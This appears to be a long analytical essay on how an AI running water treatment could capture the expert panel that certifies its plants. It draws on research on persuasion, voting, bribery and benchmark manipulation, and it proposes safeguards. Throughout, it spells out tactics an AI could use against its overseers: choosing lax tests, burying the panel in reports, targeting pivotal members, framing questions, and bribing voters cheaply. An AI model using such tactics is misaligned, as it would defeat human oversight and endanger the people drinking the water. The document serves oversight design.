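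Bayes's rule doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the judge's beliefs to average out to 30 percent, and they do. She is 50 percent sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40. The prosecutor gains by making her just sure enough to convict in as many cases as possible. She makes the right decision 70 percent of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone, so she gains nothing from the investigation.

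### An AI that chooses the toxicity tests

*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that chooses which animal tests to run first. A water AI could be in a similar position. Suppose it has changed the treatment at all 100 plants, and the panel considers each plant 30 percent likely to have safe water. The panel certifies a plant if it thinks the water is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. The AI proposes the three-week blood test, which safe water always passes and unsafe water passes 3/7 of the time.

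The AI sends the panel every result, and the panel knows the test's error rate. The panel still certifies 60 plants, 30 of which are unsafe. A perfect test would have produced only 30 certificates. The AI only needs to know how often the test misses the damage, not which plants are unsafe. If the AI would have proposed a better test had the blood test's errors reduced the number of certificates, this is capture under the two-part test, even though the AI hid nothing.

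A stricter standard of proof would help a great deal. If the panel certified only plants that were at least 90 percent likely to be safe, the AI could get at most about 33 certificates on average, since 0.30 / 0.90 ≈ 0.33. Only about three of those plants would be unsafe.

The designers could also score the AI by the panel's stated probability that each plant is safe, instead of counting certificates. A panel that follows Bayes's rule will state probabilities that average 30 percent whichever test the AI chooses, so the choice would not affect the AI's expected score. Kamenica and Gentzkow find something similar for a lobbyist trying to influence a politician who sets a policy on a sliding scale. Depending on how far their interests agree, the lobbyist does best by paying for a fully informative study or for none. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that when biased studies do help a lobbyist, it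 may be because the audience isn't fully rational or because the lobbyist can distort the results.

A second test of the panel's own would also be useful. Under the prosecutor's method, a pass on the blood test only just justifies a certificate, so even weak extra evidence of harm would be enough to refuse one. But the AI can adapt to a second test it knows about. If that test catches 20 percent of the unsafe plants that reach it, the AI can propose a slightly laxer first test and still get 60 certificates. A second test that the AI expects reduces that number only if it catches more than about 57 percent of the unsafe plants that reach it. A surprise test helps even if it is much less accurate.

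### Too much information, or only one source of it

In practice, panel members don't have time to weigh every result. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner describes how companies can gain control over American regulators by giving them too much information. The law requires an agency to consider all the comments it receives on a proposed rule, but does little to make anyone keep them short. Companies can send letters, technical memoranda, formal comments and petitions for years. Public interest groups often lack the money and expertise to keep reading, so they drop out, and the agency loses the people most likely to notice what is wrong or irrelevant.

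Wagner calls this *information capture*. It can happen even when officials are determined to resist, since a company "need only wear them down". A legal system that rewards long submissions can produce the same result even if the company doesn't intend it.

An AI could overwhelm a panel much more easily than a company can. Suppose it sends a 400-page report on each of the 100 plants every year. If each of the nine members can read 2,000 pages carefully, they can cover at most 45 plants, and only if no two read the same report. For the rest, they will probably rely on the AI's summaries. Wagner suggests requiring participants to filter their own submissions and using advisory panels to balance an agency's attention. A page limit for the water AI would be a simple filter, but it would also give the AI a reason to leave things out. A searchable archive of the full data would let others check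 what it omitted.

A panel can also depend too much on the regulated party for data. If the AI controls every sensor and the panel has no laboratory, the panel will have nothing to judge by if it rejects the AI's measurements. The AI would also decide what to measure. If nobody measures a new by-product of disinfection, even an honest panel will have no evidence against the by-product.

### How persuasive AI systems are

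The simulations and the prosecutor example assume that people follow Bayes's rule when they respond to evidence. Experiments show that AI systems can effectively change real people's minds, and that people are bad at telling when they shouldn't be persuaded.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how much British people's agreement with political statements changed after they talked with an AI that was trying to persuade them. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Between 36 and 42 percent of one model's effect remained after a month.

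*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders who could win cash prizes. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved the volunteers, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them.

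| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Volunteers could hardly tell when their partner made things up.

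The AI's lead was only slightly smaller among better informed volunteers (5.4 points) than among less informed ones (7.0 points). Its effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. A single conversation may therefore matter little to a panel that votes months later, but an AI that briefs the panel every week could renew the effect.

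Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but its effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated. A panel member might vote differently after talking to an AI, even if their stated opinions have not changed.

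### Advisers that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. Before the last conversation, the AI had argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for one that had always been right. Without this feedback, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the one that had always been right 38 percent.

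A water panel often has to work without feedback, because kidney disease may take years to appear. Even prompt feedback isn't complete protection, since in the experiment that provided it, an AI with a perfect record could still talk people into a false answer on the last question. An AI that is honest whenever the panel can check its answers will earn trust that it can use to mislead the panel on other questions.

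### Evidence from specialists

The participants in these persuasion experiments were students and online volunteers. The closest evidence on specialists comes from medicine, where researchers have mostly studied whether doctors accept advice on individual cases, not whether an AI can change their standards over years.

Bad advice can mislead even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. These figures don't predict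 how often radiologists are misled at work, because the suggestions were simulated and contained more errors than would be usual in a real product.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians who were wrong accepted correct AI advice 64 percent of the time, and those who were right resisted incorrect advice 65 percent of the time. When physicians thought a cited source supported the AI's answer, they accepted 77 percent of correct advice and resisted 35 percent of incorrect advice. When they saw no such support, they accepted 34 percent of correct advice and resisted 92 percent of incorrect advice. An AI that can find a real paper to support almost any conclusion could therefore be especially persuasive to people who try to check its sources.

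Written or visual explanations may not do much to protect experts against biased AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the AI showed images to explain its reasoning.

### When experts do their own work with AI

An AI can influence experts without trying to persuade them, because they use it for their own research. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that about 30 percent of messages to ChatGPT concern paid work. In the Google paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that developers are already building AI peer reviewers and AI scientists. They warn that experts may lose skills they no longer practice, and that AI systems that organize knowledge will affect which parts of it people can still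 find.

Weatherall and colleagues point out that people who write literature reviews have to choose what to include, and that their own beliefs can affect the choice without any intention to mislead. If all nine toxicologists ask the same AI for the ten most important papers on a solvent, its choice affects all of them. This undermines the advice to listen to more scientists, because a member who reads twenty scientists through one AI's summary is relying on one source, and that source might leave out all the results that would have corrected it.

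Peer review affects what becomes part of the literature. An AI reviewer that is slightly harsher on ten-year studies than on three-week blood tests would leave fewer long studies for anyone to cite, even if each of its criticisms was fair. An AI could also influence a ruling by writing the first draft, because members would have to notice what is missing before they could object to it. The size of these effects will depend on how carefully members check the AI's work, and they may check less as that work gets better.

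### Experts who defer to an AI that defers to them

Language models also give weight to experts. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) finds that human experts' answers influence models more than other models' answers do. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), saying that a physician had a perfect record made models about 9 percent easier to persuade. If the experts also rely on the AI, each can mistake its own opinion, repeated by the other, for new evidence.

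Suppose a single weak study makes both the panel and the AI 60 percent confident that a solvent is harmless. The panel hears the AI's opinion, treats it as independent evidence, and becomes 69 percent confident. The AI treats the panel's new opinion the same way and becomes 77 percent confident. After each hears from the other once more, the panel is 88 percent confident and the AI 96 percent, although neither has any evidence beyond the original study.

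This can happen even to an AI with a subject-tracking goal, unless it works out how much of each verdict came from its own advice. An AI with a verdict-tracking goal has no reason to work that out. If the panel certifies whatever the AI recommends, the goal that was supposed to depend on human experts depends instead on the AI's own recommendations.

Whether experts should defer to a more accurate AI is disputed. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should treat the AI's output as one strong reason among others. He rejects the argument that they should replace their own judgment with a reliably better source's because mixing the two will lower their accuracy. People should reconsider deferring if the question is outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, if the AI makes recurring errors, if a comparable authority disagrees, or if they know something the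 AI probably didn't consider.

For an individual patient, the case for following the better source may be strong, but a panel whose job is to check the AI has an additional reason to keep its own judgment. Even if the AI is right more often than the toxicologists, a panel that copies the AI's answers can't catch its mistakes. The panel may be more useful if it is slightly less accurate than the AI but makes different errors.

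### Panels that use AI judges

Designers might replace some of the toxicologists with AI judges, which can read far more and don't get tired. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much such judges' decisions depend on the quality of the advocates. They used fifteen appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides, and twenty model setups each decided which side should win, with the advocates randomly assigned.

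If the advocate made no difference, each would win half the time. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and more than 90 percent of the time. In the setups that used large commercial models, the stronger advocate won about 60 to 63 percent of the time on average, a smaller effect than in most other setups. These cases had no agreed right answer, so the results don't measure how often good advocacy would lead a judge to a false conclusion about something like kidney damage. Suttle and Lillis also warn that a judge can seem hard to persuade because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

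AI judges would also be much easier to practice on than a human panel. If the water AI can access a copy of an AI judge, it can try many versions of a report on it and submit the one that works best. Keeping the judge's exact model and instructions secret would make this harder, though a report that works on several similar models may work on the secret one too.

### The cost of keeping the AI away

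Designers could seal the panel off from the AI, but the panel would then also lose honest corrections. *AI Consilium* summarizes a 2026 randomized trial in which doctors diagnosed patients more accurately with AI help than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy below the level without AI.

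Access to AI doesn't always improve experts' judgments. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access missed most of the help it could have given them.

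The physicians' rates of accepting correct and incorrect advice give a rough idea of what a panel would lose. Consider 100 cases in which the AI and an expert disagree and one of them is right. If an honest AI is right in 80 of them, the experts will accept about 51 corrections and be misled about seven times, a net gain of 44 correct answers. At these rates, contact improves the experts' accuracy if the AI is right in more than about 36 of the 100. A captor could stay above that figure and still do serious harm by giving good advice on minor questions and bad advice on the few that affect most of its certificates.

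The designers therefore need to check how the AI's advice affects the panel on important questions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) similarly tests whether conversations with AI change people's views in the same way as earlier deliberative polls, in which people discussed the same proposals. For the water panel, a separate group of toxicologists could study the full record of a few important cases without the AI's help. If they regularly refused plants that the briefed panel certified, the designers would have reason to examine the briefings.

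## Influence over how separate opinions become one verdict

A panel of nine toxicologists needs some rule for turning their opinions into one verdict. An AI can influence this step without changing most members' views of the water, because it may need only one more vote or a differently worded question. It can also exploit outsiders' trust in experts who agree.

### Why agreement counts as evidence

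The French philosopher Condorcet gave the standard reason for this trust in 1785, in what people now call the jury theorem. Suppose the members of a group are equally accurate, and each answers a yes-or-no question correctly more than half the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one member's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Then the majority is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

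If each of the nine toxicologists is right 70 percent of the time, the chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9−*k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* toxicologists from nine. Adding up the chances for *k* from five to nine shows that the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. All nine are right only 4 percent of the time (0.7^9 ≈ 0.04), and they are almost never all wrong.

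These figures change if members rely on the same evidence summary, which an AI may have written. Suppose the summary is also right 70 percent of the time, and members who rely on it vote for the verdict it supports.

| Members who rely on the summary | Majority is right | Panel is unanimous | Unanimous verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 4% | 99.95% |
| Three | 82% | 8% | 99.7% |
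| Five | 70% | 17% | 98.6% |
| All nine | 70% | 100% | 70% |

As more members rely on the summary, they agree more often but their verdict becomes less accurate. Once five of the nine members rely on it, they form a majority and the other four no longer affect the verdict. If all nine rely on it, the vote is unanimous but wrong 30 percent of the time. An outsider who assumes that the members worked independently will be almost certain that the verdict is right.

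Requiring a supermajority doesn't solve this. Suppose each of the nine members is right 70 percent of the time about both safe and unsafe plants. If they work independently and five votes are enough, the panel certifies 90 percent of safe plants and 10 percent of unsafe ones. If seven votes are required, it certifies 0.4 percent of unsafe plants but only 46 percent of safe ones. If all nine members use the same summary and vote the same way, the panel certifies 70 percent of safe plants and 30 percent of unsafe ones under either rule.

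A long run of unanimous verdicts may be a better warning sign. On a nine-member panel, independent members who are each right 70 percent of the time should disagree in 96 percent of cases. But if the cases are easy and each member is right 99 percent of the time, the panel will be unanimous in 91 percent of them. An auditor therefore needs some idea of how hard the cases were.

### When agreement becomes the target

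Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a measure can separate it from its goal. All four can happen to a panel whose designers treat the number of votes as a measure of safety:

- In the regressional variant, selecting for a high measure also selects for luck. If the AI compares 100 treatments and adopts the one with the most votes, its water will tend to be worse than the votes suggest.
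- In the extremal variant, the usual relationship between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values. Eight votes may normally indicate safer water than six, but a panel that votes nine to nil 200 times in a row may have stopped examining the evidence.
- In the causal variant, the people who rely on the measure act in a way that breaks its link with the goal. If the designers make members deliberate until they all agree, the votes become unanimous without the water becoming any cleaner.
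- In the adversarial variant, someone with a different goal exploits the measure. If a unanimous vote exempts a plant from further inspection, the AI gains by winning over the last dissenter.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional variant of Goodhart's law unavoidable with any inexact measure. The adversarial variant is the closest to capture. A panel's voting rule affects how much influence an AI needs to capture the panel.

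### Finding the votes that matter

A member's vote is *pivotal* if changing it would change the verdict. On a panel of nine that decides by majority, a vote is pivotal only when the other eight split four to four. Suppose four members are certain to vote to certify a plant, four are certain to vote against, and the ninth is equally likely to do either. If an AI raises the ninth member's chance of voting to certify from 50 to 90 percent, the plant's chance of certification rises by the same amount. Smaller changes in the other members' confidence would not affect the verdict if their votes stayed the same. The AI could use records of past votes to predict who will be undecided.

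An AI that can't identify a pivotal member can instead influence every member slightly. Suppose each member of a nine-person panel independently votes to certify borderline plants 50 percent of the time, and better-written reports raise this to 60 percent. The panel's chance of certifying such a plant rises from 50 to 73 percent. Majority voting amplifies a small bias just as it amplifies a small advantage in accuracy.

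An auditor who examines members one at a time could easily miss this. Out of 100 borderline plants, a member who used to vote for about 50 would now vote for about 60, and a total that high occurs by chance about one time in 35. But the panel would certify about 73 plants instead of about 50, which would almost never happen by chance.

### Bribes that cost almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that bribing a panel of nine can be far cheaper than bribing one official if the briber can reward decisive votes differently from others. A 2004 version of the paper gives the example of a developer who wants to buy a green area from three neighbors for a very low price. All three oppose the sale. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus enough to make up for the loss of the green area if their vote is decisive.

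The same scheme could work on the water panel. Suppose each member would give up $10,000 to stop the panel from certifying an unsafe plant. The AI promises each of them $1 for a vote to certify, and another $10,000 if the vote is pivotal. If a member's vote is not pivotal, she can't change the verdict, so she gains a dollar by voting to certify. If it is pivotal, she gets $10,001, which is more than she would give up to prevent the certification. Voting to certify is therefore better for her however the others vote.

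If all nine members reason this way, they all vote to certify. No single vote is pivotal, so the AI pays $9 in total. Bribing a single official with the same preferences would have cost about $10,000. Talking to each other doesn't help the members unless they can make binding agreements, because each still does better by voting to certify.

The table applies Dal Bó's results to this panel.

| How the decision is made | Approximate cost of the bribe |
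|---|---|
| One official decides | $10,000 |
| Majority of nine, and the briber sees every vote | $9 |
| The same, but voting to certify also costs each member $500 in reputation | $4,500 |
| Majority of nine in a secret ballot | $50,000 |
| All nine must agree | $90,000 |

A secret ballot helps because the briber cannot tell whose vote was pivotal. The briber can pay only for the result, so it has to compensate five members in full. The panel should also keep the vote count secret, since a count of nine to zero shows how everyone voted.

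A drawback of secret voting is that nobody can hold members responsible for their votes. Secrecy still gives better protection if a bad public vote damages a member's reputation by $500, but public voting does once the damage exceeds about $5,600, because the briber has to compensate all nine members for it. Dal Bó accordingly favors secret voting in general elections but sees a case for public voting in legislatures, where voters can punish representatives for bad votes.

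Publishing dissents involves the same trade-off. A signed dissent gives outsiders an argument to check and gives its author a reputation to protect, but it also shows the AI which expert to try to influence next. Publishing the reasons without names would keep much of the benefit, although on a panel of nine the writing style may still reveal the author.

Requiring a unanimous vote to issue a certificate makes it harder for the AI to obtain one. But if the panel must also be unanimous to withdraw a certificate, the AI can keep it by controlling only one member. If withdrawal takes seven votes, three members can block it. Certificates that expire would avoid this problem, as they would the problem of empty seats.

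Dal Bó also considers letting members switch to unanimity after they hear the briber's offers. If any one member can make the switch, the briber has to satisfy everyone. If all nine have to approve the switch, the briber can block it by paying only one of them about $10,000.

Bribery is cheapest when members care about the verdict but have no scruples about how they vote. Real toxicologists would probably be harder to bribe, and many would report the offer. The members also have to believe that the AI will pay. Dal Bó notes that a company dealing with one committee after another can build a reputation for keeping its promises, and an AI that works with a panel for years might do the same. It would not need money if it could offer early access to data or help with grant applications.

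### Persuading a panel through one member

An AI can also persuade members without offering them anything. In *Consensus Building* (2007), Caillaud and Tirole study a sponsor who wants a group to approve a project and chooses which members get detailed information. Reading it takes effort, so some members may prefer to follow a colleague who has already read it. The working paper uses the term "informational pivot" for a member whose support can win over enough of the others.

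Suppose a kidney specialist and a chemist both have to approve a new treatment, and each approves only if it is more likely than not to meet his or her own standard. They apply different standards:

- The treatment has a 45 percent chance of meeting the specialist's standard.
- It has a 40 percent chance of meeting the chemist's.
- It has a 30 percent chance of meeting both.

If both read a full report that settles the matter, they both approve the treatment 30 percent of the time. The AI can get more approvals by giving the report only to the specialist, who approves the treatment 45 percent of the time. When the specialist approves, the chemist can infer that the treatment has a 67 percent chance of meeting her own standard (0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67), so she approves it without reading the report. The treatment therefore passes 45 percent of the time, and in a third of those cases it fails the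 chemist's standard.

Adding the specialist has made approval more likely. If the chemist had decided alone, she would have read the report and approved the treatment 40 percent of the time. Caillaud and Tirole find more generally that giving another person a veto can help the sponsor, even when every member starts out reluctant. A sponsor may also gain by keeping members unsure whether their colleagues already support the proposal.

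Recording opinions before discussion can prevent this kind of cascade. If the chemist has to read the report and write down her verdict before she hears the specialist's, the treatment passes only 30 percent of the time. The panel can then discuss the case and vote again, so members can still correct each other. If a panel votes five to four against a plant before discussion and nine to nil to certify it afterwards, an auditor knows which discussion to examine. But early recording can't make opinions independent if members have all read the same summary.

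### The order and wording of questions

Whoever sets a panel's agenda can sometimes choose the outcome without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose the panel has to choose between a filter, ultraviolet light and chlorine:

- Three members prefer the filter, then ultraviolet light, then chlorine.
- Three prefer ultraviolet light, then chlorine, then the filter.
- Three prefer chlorine, then the filter, then ultraviolet light.

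The panel prefers the filter to ultraviolet light, ultraviolet light to chlorine, and chlorine to the filter, each by six votes to three. To get chlorine chosen, the AI can propose a first vote between the filter and ultraviolet light. The filter wins, then loses to chlorine. Starting with a different pair would produce a different winner. This works only when the panel's preferences form a cycle, which Condorcet also described. If one option would beat each of the others, it wins whatever the order of the votes.

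Splitting up a question can also reverse the answer. Suppose a plant deserves a certificate only if its solvent level is harmless and its measurements are reliable.

| Members | Is the level harmless? | Are the measurements reliable? | Should the plant get a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three | Yes | No | No |
| Three | No | Yes | No |
| Verdict | Yes, 6–3 | Yes, 6–3 | No, 3–6 |

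An AI that wants the certificate would propose voting on the two conditions separately. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox.

Wording can also affect the verdict when the evidence is thin. Members may answer no both to "Is there convincing evidence that this water is safe?" and to "Is there convincing evidence that it is harmful?", but a no to the first question leads to a refusal, while a no to the second leads to a certificate. The designers should decide in advance who has to prove what, and let someone other than the AI write the questions. They could put a differently worded version to a second group of toxicologists. If the answers differ, the wording may have decided the case.

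### LIBOR

Until recently, a panel of banks produced LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, which was meant to show how much large banks paid to borrow from each other. Every working day, each bank submitted an estimate of its own borrowing cost, whether or not it had borrowed anything. A calculating agent discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. A British government review in 2012 put the value of contracts that relied on LIBOR at $300 trillion or more.

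Discarding extreme estimates limits how far one bank can move the average. Suppose sixteen banks submit estimates of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) above some level. The trimmed average, which uses only the middle eight estimates, is 8.5. If the lowest bank submits 101 instead of 1, an ordinary average rises by 6.25 basis points, but the trimmed average rises by only 1.

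That can still be worth a lot. A trader whose contracts cover $10 billion gains $250,000 if a three-month rate moves by one basis point in the right direction. Trimming is also much less effective against a group. If the lowest four banks all submit 101, the trimmed average rises by 4 basis points. If a fifth joins them, one of the false estimates enters the middle eight, and the average rises by 15.5.

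Britain's Financial Services Authority found that Barclays traders tried to influence the bank's dollar submissions for profit, making at least 173 requests between January 2005 and May 2009. Barclays also submitted low figures during the financial crisis because high ones might have suggested that it was in trouble. It paid about $450 million to settle with British and American authorities in 2012, and other banks later settled over their own conduct.

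It is less clear whether individual traders committed crimes. In 2022 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not proved that the submissions were false. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, because the trial judge had misdirected the jury, but it said there had been ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted him. It is also unclear from the requests how far they moved the published rate, since trimming may have removed some of their effect.

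Authorities first tried to improve the panel. Britain made it a crime to manipulate the benchmark, and a new administrator took over. The public could see each bank's submissions only after three months, so a bank could report high borrowing costs without immediately alarming the market. Authorities later replaced the panel. The last dollar panel ended in June 2023, and most new American contracts that would have used LIBOR now use a rate based on actual overnight loans.

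A water panel could use a trimmed average or a median to set a limit for a solvent. But trimming removes an unusual estimate whether it comes from a captured member or from the only one who noticed that the solvent damages kidneys. The panel could keep the trimmed figure but require a written response to each estimate it discards. It could also replace opinions with measurements, as the LIBOR reforms eventually did, for solvent levels but not for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

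### Paying experts to agree

Designers might want to pay panel members for good judgment, but they often can't check the answers. They could instead compare members' answers with each other, an approach economists call *peer prediction*. In its simplest form, it can reward members for not looking at the evidence.

Suppose two toxicologists each get $100 whenever their verdicts on a plant match. Half the plants are safe, and each toxicologist is right 70 percent of the time after studying the water. If they work independently, their verdicts match 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so each earns $58 per plant on average. If both always answer "safe", each earns $100 per plant without studying the water.

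A better design pays two members when their answers match on the same plant, minus what they would earn for matches between their answers on different plants. Members who always answer "safe" then earn nothing, because their answers match just as often on different plants as on the same one. Honest members match 58 percent of the time on the same plant and 50 percent on different plants, so they earn $8.

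This improvement fails if both members copy the AI. Suppose it recommends certifying 95 of the 100 plants. Members who follow it always give the same answer about the same plant, and their answers about different plants match about 90.5 percent of the time. They earn $9.50, more than they would by studying the water, because the payment rewards agreement whether it comes from observing the water or from following the same recommendation.

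Checking some answers against outside evidence would again make honest work pay more than copying the AI. If an independent laboratory tested a few plants and members were paid $100 for each correct verdict on them, honest members would earn an average of $70 per tested plant. Members who copied the AI would average at most $55, because at least 45 of the 95 plants it recommends are unsafe.

### A vote on a Ukrainian minerals deal

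A dispute on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, shows what can happen when voters earn rewards for agreeing. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone proposes the outcome and puts down a deposit, and the proposal stands if no one challenges it in time.

Challenges can lead to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, with each person's voting power depending on how many tokens they hold. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes how voters submit sealed votes and reveal them later. UMA's *Known Issues*, which describes the first version of the system, says that voters who match the majority get newly created tokens and the rest pay a penalty.

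In March 2025 people had traded about $7 million in contracts on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that somebody prematurely proposed "yes" and somebody else challenged it. A vote then upheld "yes", although public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement existed. According to Cryptonewz (2025), Polymarket acknowledged that the market had settled too soon, but stood by the vote and denied that this was a market failure justifying refunds.

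Many users suspected that someone with a large number of tokens had manipulated the vote. These accounts document a wrong result, but they don't establish who caused it or why. Honest people might have contributed. The survey *SoK* (2025) suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a false answer early. Sealed votes don't prevent this if voters discuss the case beforehand, and Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders debating outcomes in an online chatroom.

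Later reports support the concern about concentrated power but don't establish what happened in March. The survey found that the top five wallets controlled 45.6 percent of votes and that the top thirteen controlled more than 65 percent, which is enough to pass a verdict. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to live Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. This shows a conflict of interest, but not that those votes changed outcomes.

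UMA's chief executive told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets are generally viewed with suspicion. Vigna (2026) reported in July, in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, that a lawsuit alleges the process is open to manipulation.

Unclear wording has contributed to other disputes. The company Strategy sold bitcoin in late May 2026 but disclosed the sale on June 1, and traders disagreed about whether a contract on a sale "by May 31" required confirmation by that date. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a larger dispute over whether an interim agreement met a contract's requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities. In such cases both readings are defensible, so a wealthy voter can choose either without supporting an obvious falsehood.

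UMA has since changed who can propose outcomes. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) describes an optional list of approved proposers, and OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes newer contracts that also allow different deposit sizes and restrictions on settlement. These changes could prevent some premature proposals, but they don't remove the token vote, which still decided disputes in autumn 2026, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026).

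### What a verdict costs and what it is worth

UMA's designers tried to make corruption unprofitable. Their stated rule is that buying 51 percent of the tokens should cost more than anyone could gain by corrupting a vote. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* reports that 98.6 percent of outcomes pass without a dispute. Most of those outcomes may well be right, but the lack of a dispute is another form of agreement and doesn't prove that they are.

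Buying tokens may also cost far more than bribing the people who already hold them. According to UMA's documentation, a bribe can succeed if it exceeds twice the normal reward. Suppose voters hold 20 million tokens worth $1 each, and the reward is one cent per token when everyone votes honestly. If the holders of only half the tokens vote honestly, they share the same total and get two cents per token. An attacker who offers the other holders slightly more than two cents per token can win them over for about $200,000, while buying their tokens would cost $10 million.

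The holders could lose their whole investment if the attack destroys confidence in the token. But each small holder has almost no effect on whether the attack succeeds, so taking the bribe still pays, much as in Dal Bó's example. UMA proposes that holders respond to a bribe by voting for higher rewards, which only works if they learn about the bribe in time. A successful attack may also lower the token's price, which makes the next attack cheaper.

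The value that depends on a verdict can also be hard to calculate. UMA warns in its documentation that outsiders can write contracts that rely on its verdicts without registering them, so the possible profit from corruption may be larger than anyone knows. A water panel could have the same problem if insurers, home buyers and neighboring towns came to rely on its certificates.

Liu and colleagues propose that voters put up deposits, and that a disputed market go to a vote only if controlling the vote would require deposits at least as large as the possible gain from that market. Anyone could appeal to a more trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the deposits of people who had voted for a false answer. In a simulation based on past Polymarket disputes, under the main assumptions about cost, the reward needed to attract enough voters was no more than about $120 for 99 percent of the markets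 that met the deposit requirement. The design depends on the reviewer being right, which gives an attacker a reason to influence the reviewer.

Fines might not deter the water AI, because it gains certificates rather than money, but its designers can reduce how much each vote is worth to it. In the earlier example, one looser standard produced 35 extra certificates, so one pivotal vote could be worth 35 points to the AI. If that standard applied at only five plants until outside tests confirmed that their water was safe, the same vote would initially be worth at most 5 points.

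## Rotating, randomly drawn and sealed panels

Lowering the value of each vote gives the AI less reason to influence the panel. Designers can also make influence harder by controlling how members get their seats, how long they serve and whom they talk to.

### Drawing members by lot

A fair lottery prevents an AI from influencing who joins a panel by giving an official a slanted shortlist. If the designers draw the nine members at random from all qualified toxicologists, the AI doesn't know in advance whom to persuade, so it would have to influence a large part of the pool to be confident of a majority.

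Suppose some of the toxicologists in a large pool would already vote as the AI wants. The table shows the chance that they hold a majority on the panel, calculated with the same formula as the jury theorem example. It also shows the chance for a panel of 25, where a majority is 13 votes.

| Captured share of the pool | Captured majority, panel of 9 | Captured majority, panel of 25 |
|---|---|---|
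| 20% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 10% | 2% |
| 40% | 27% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% | 85% |

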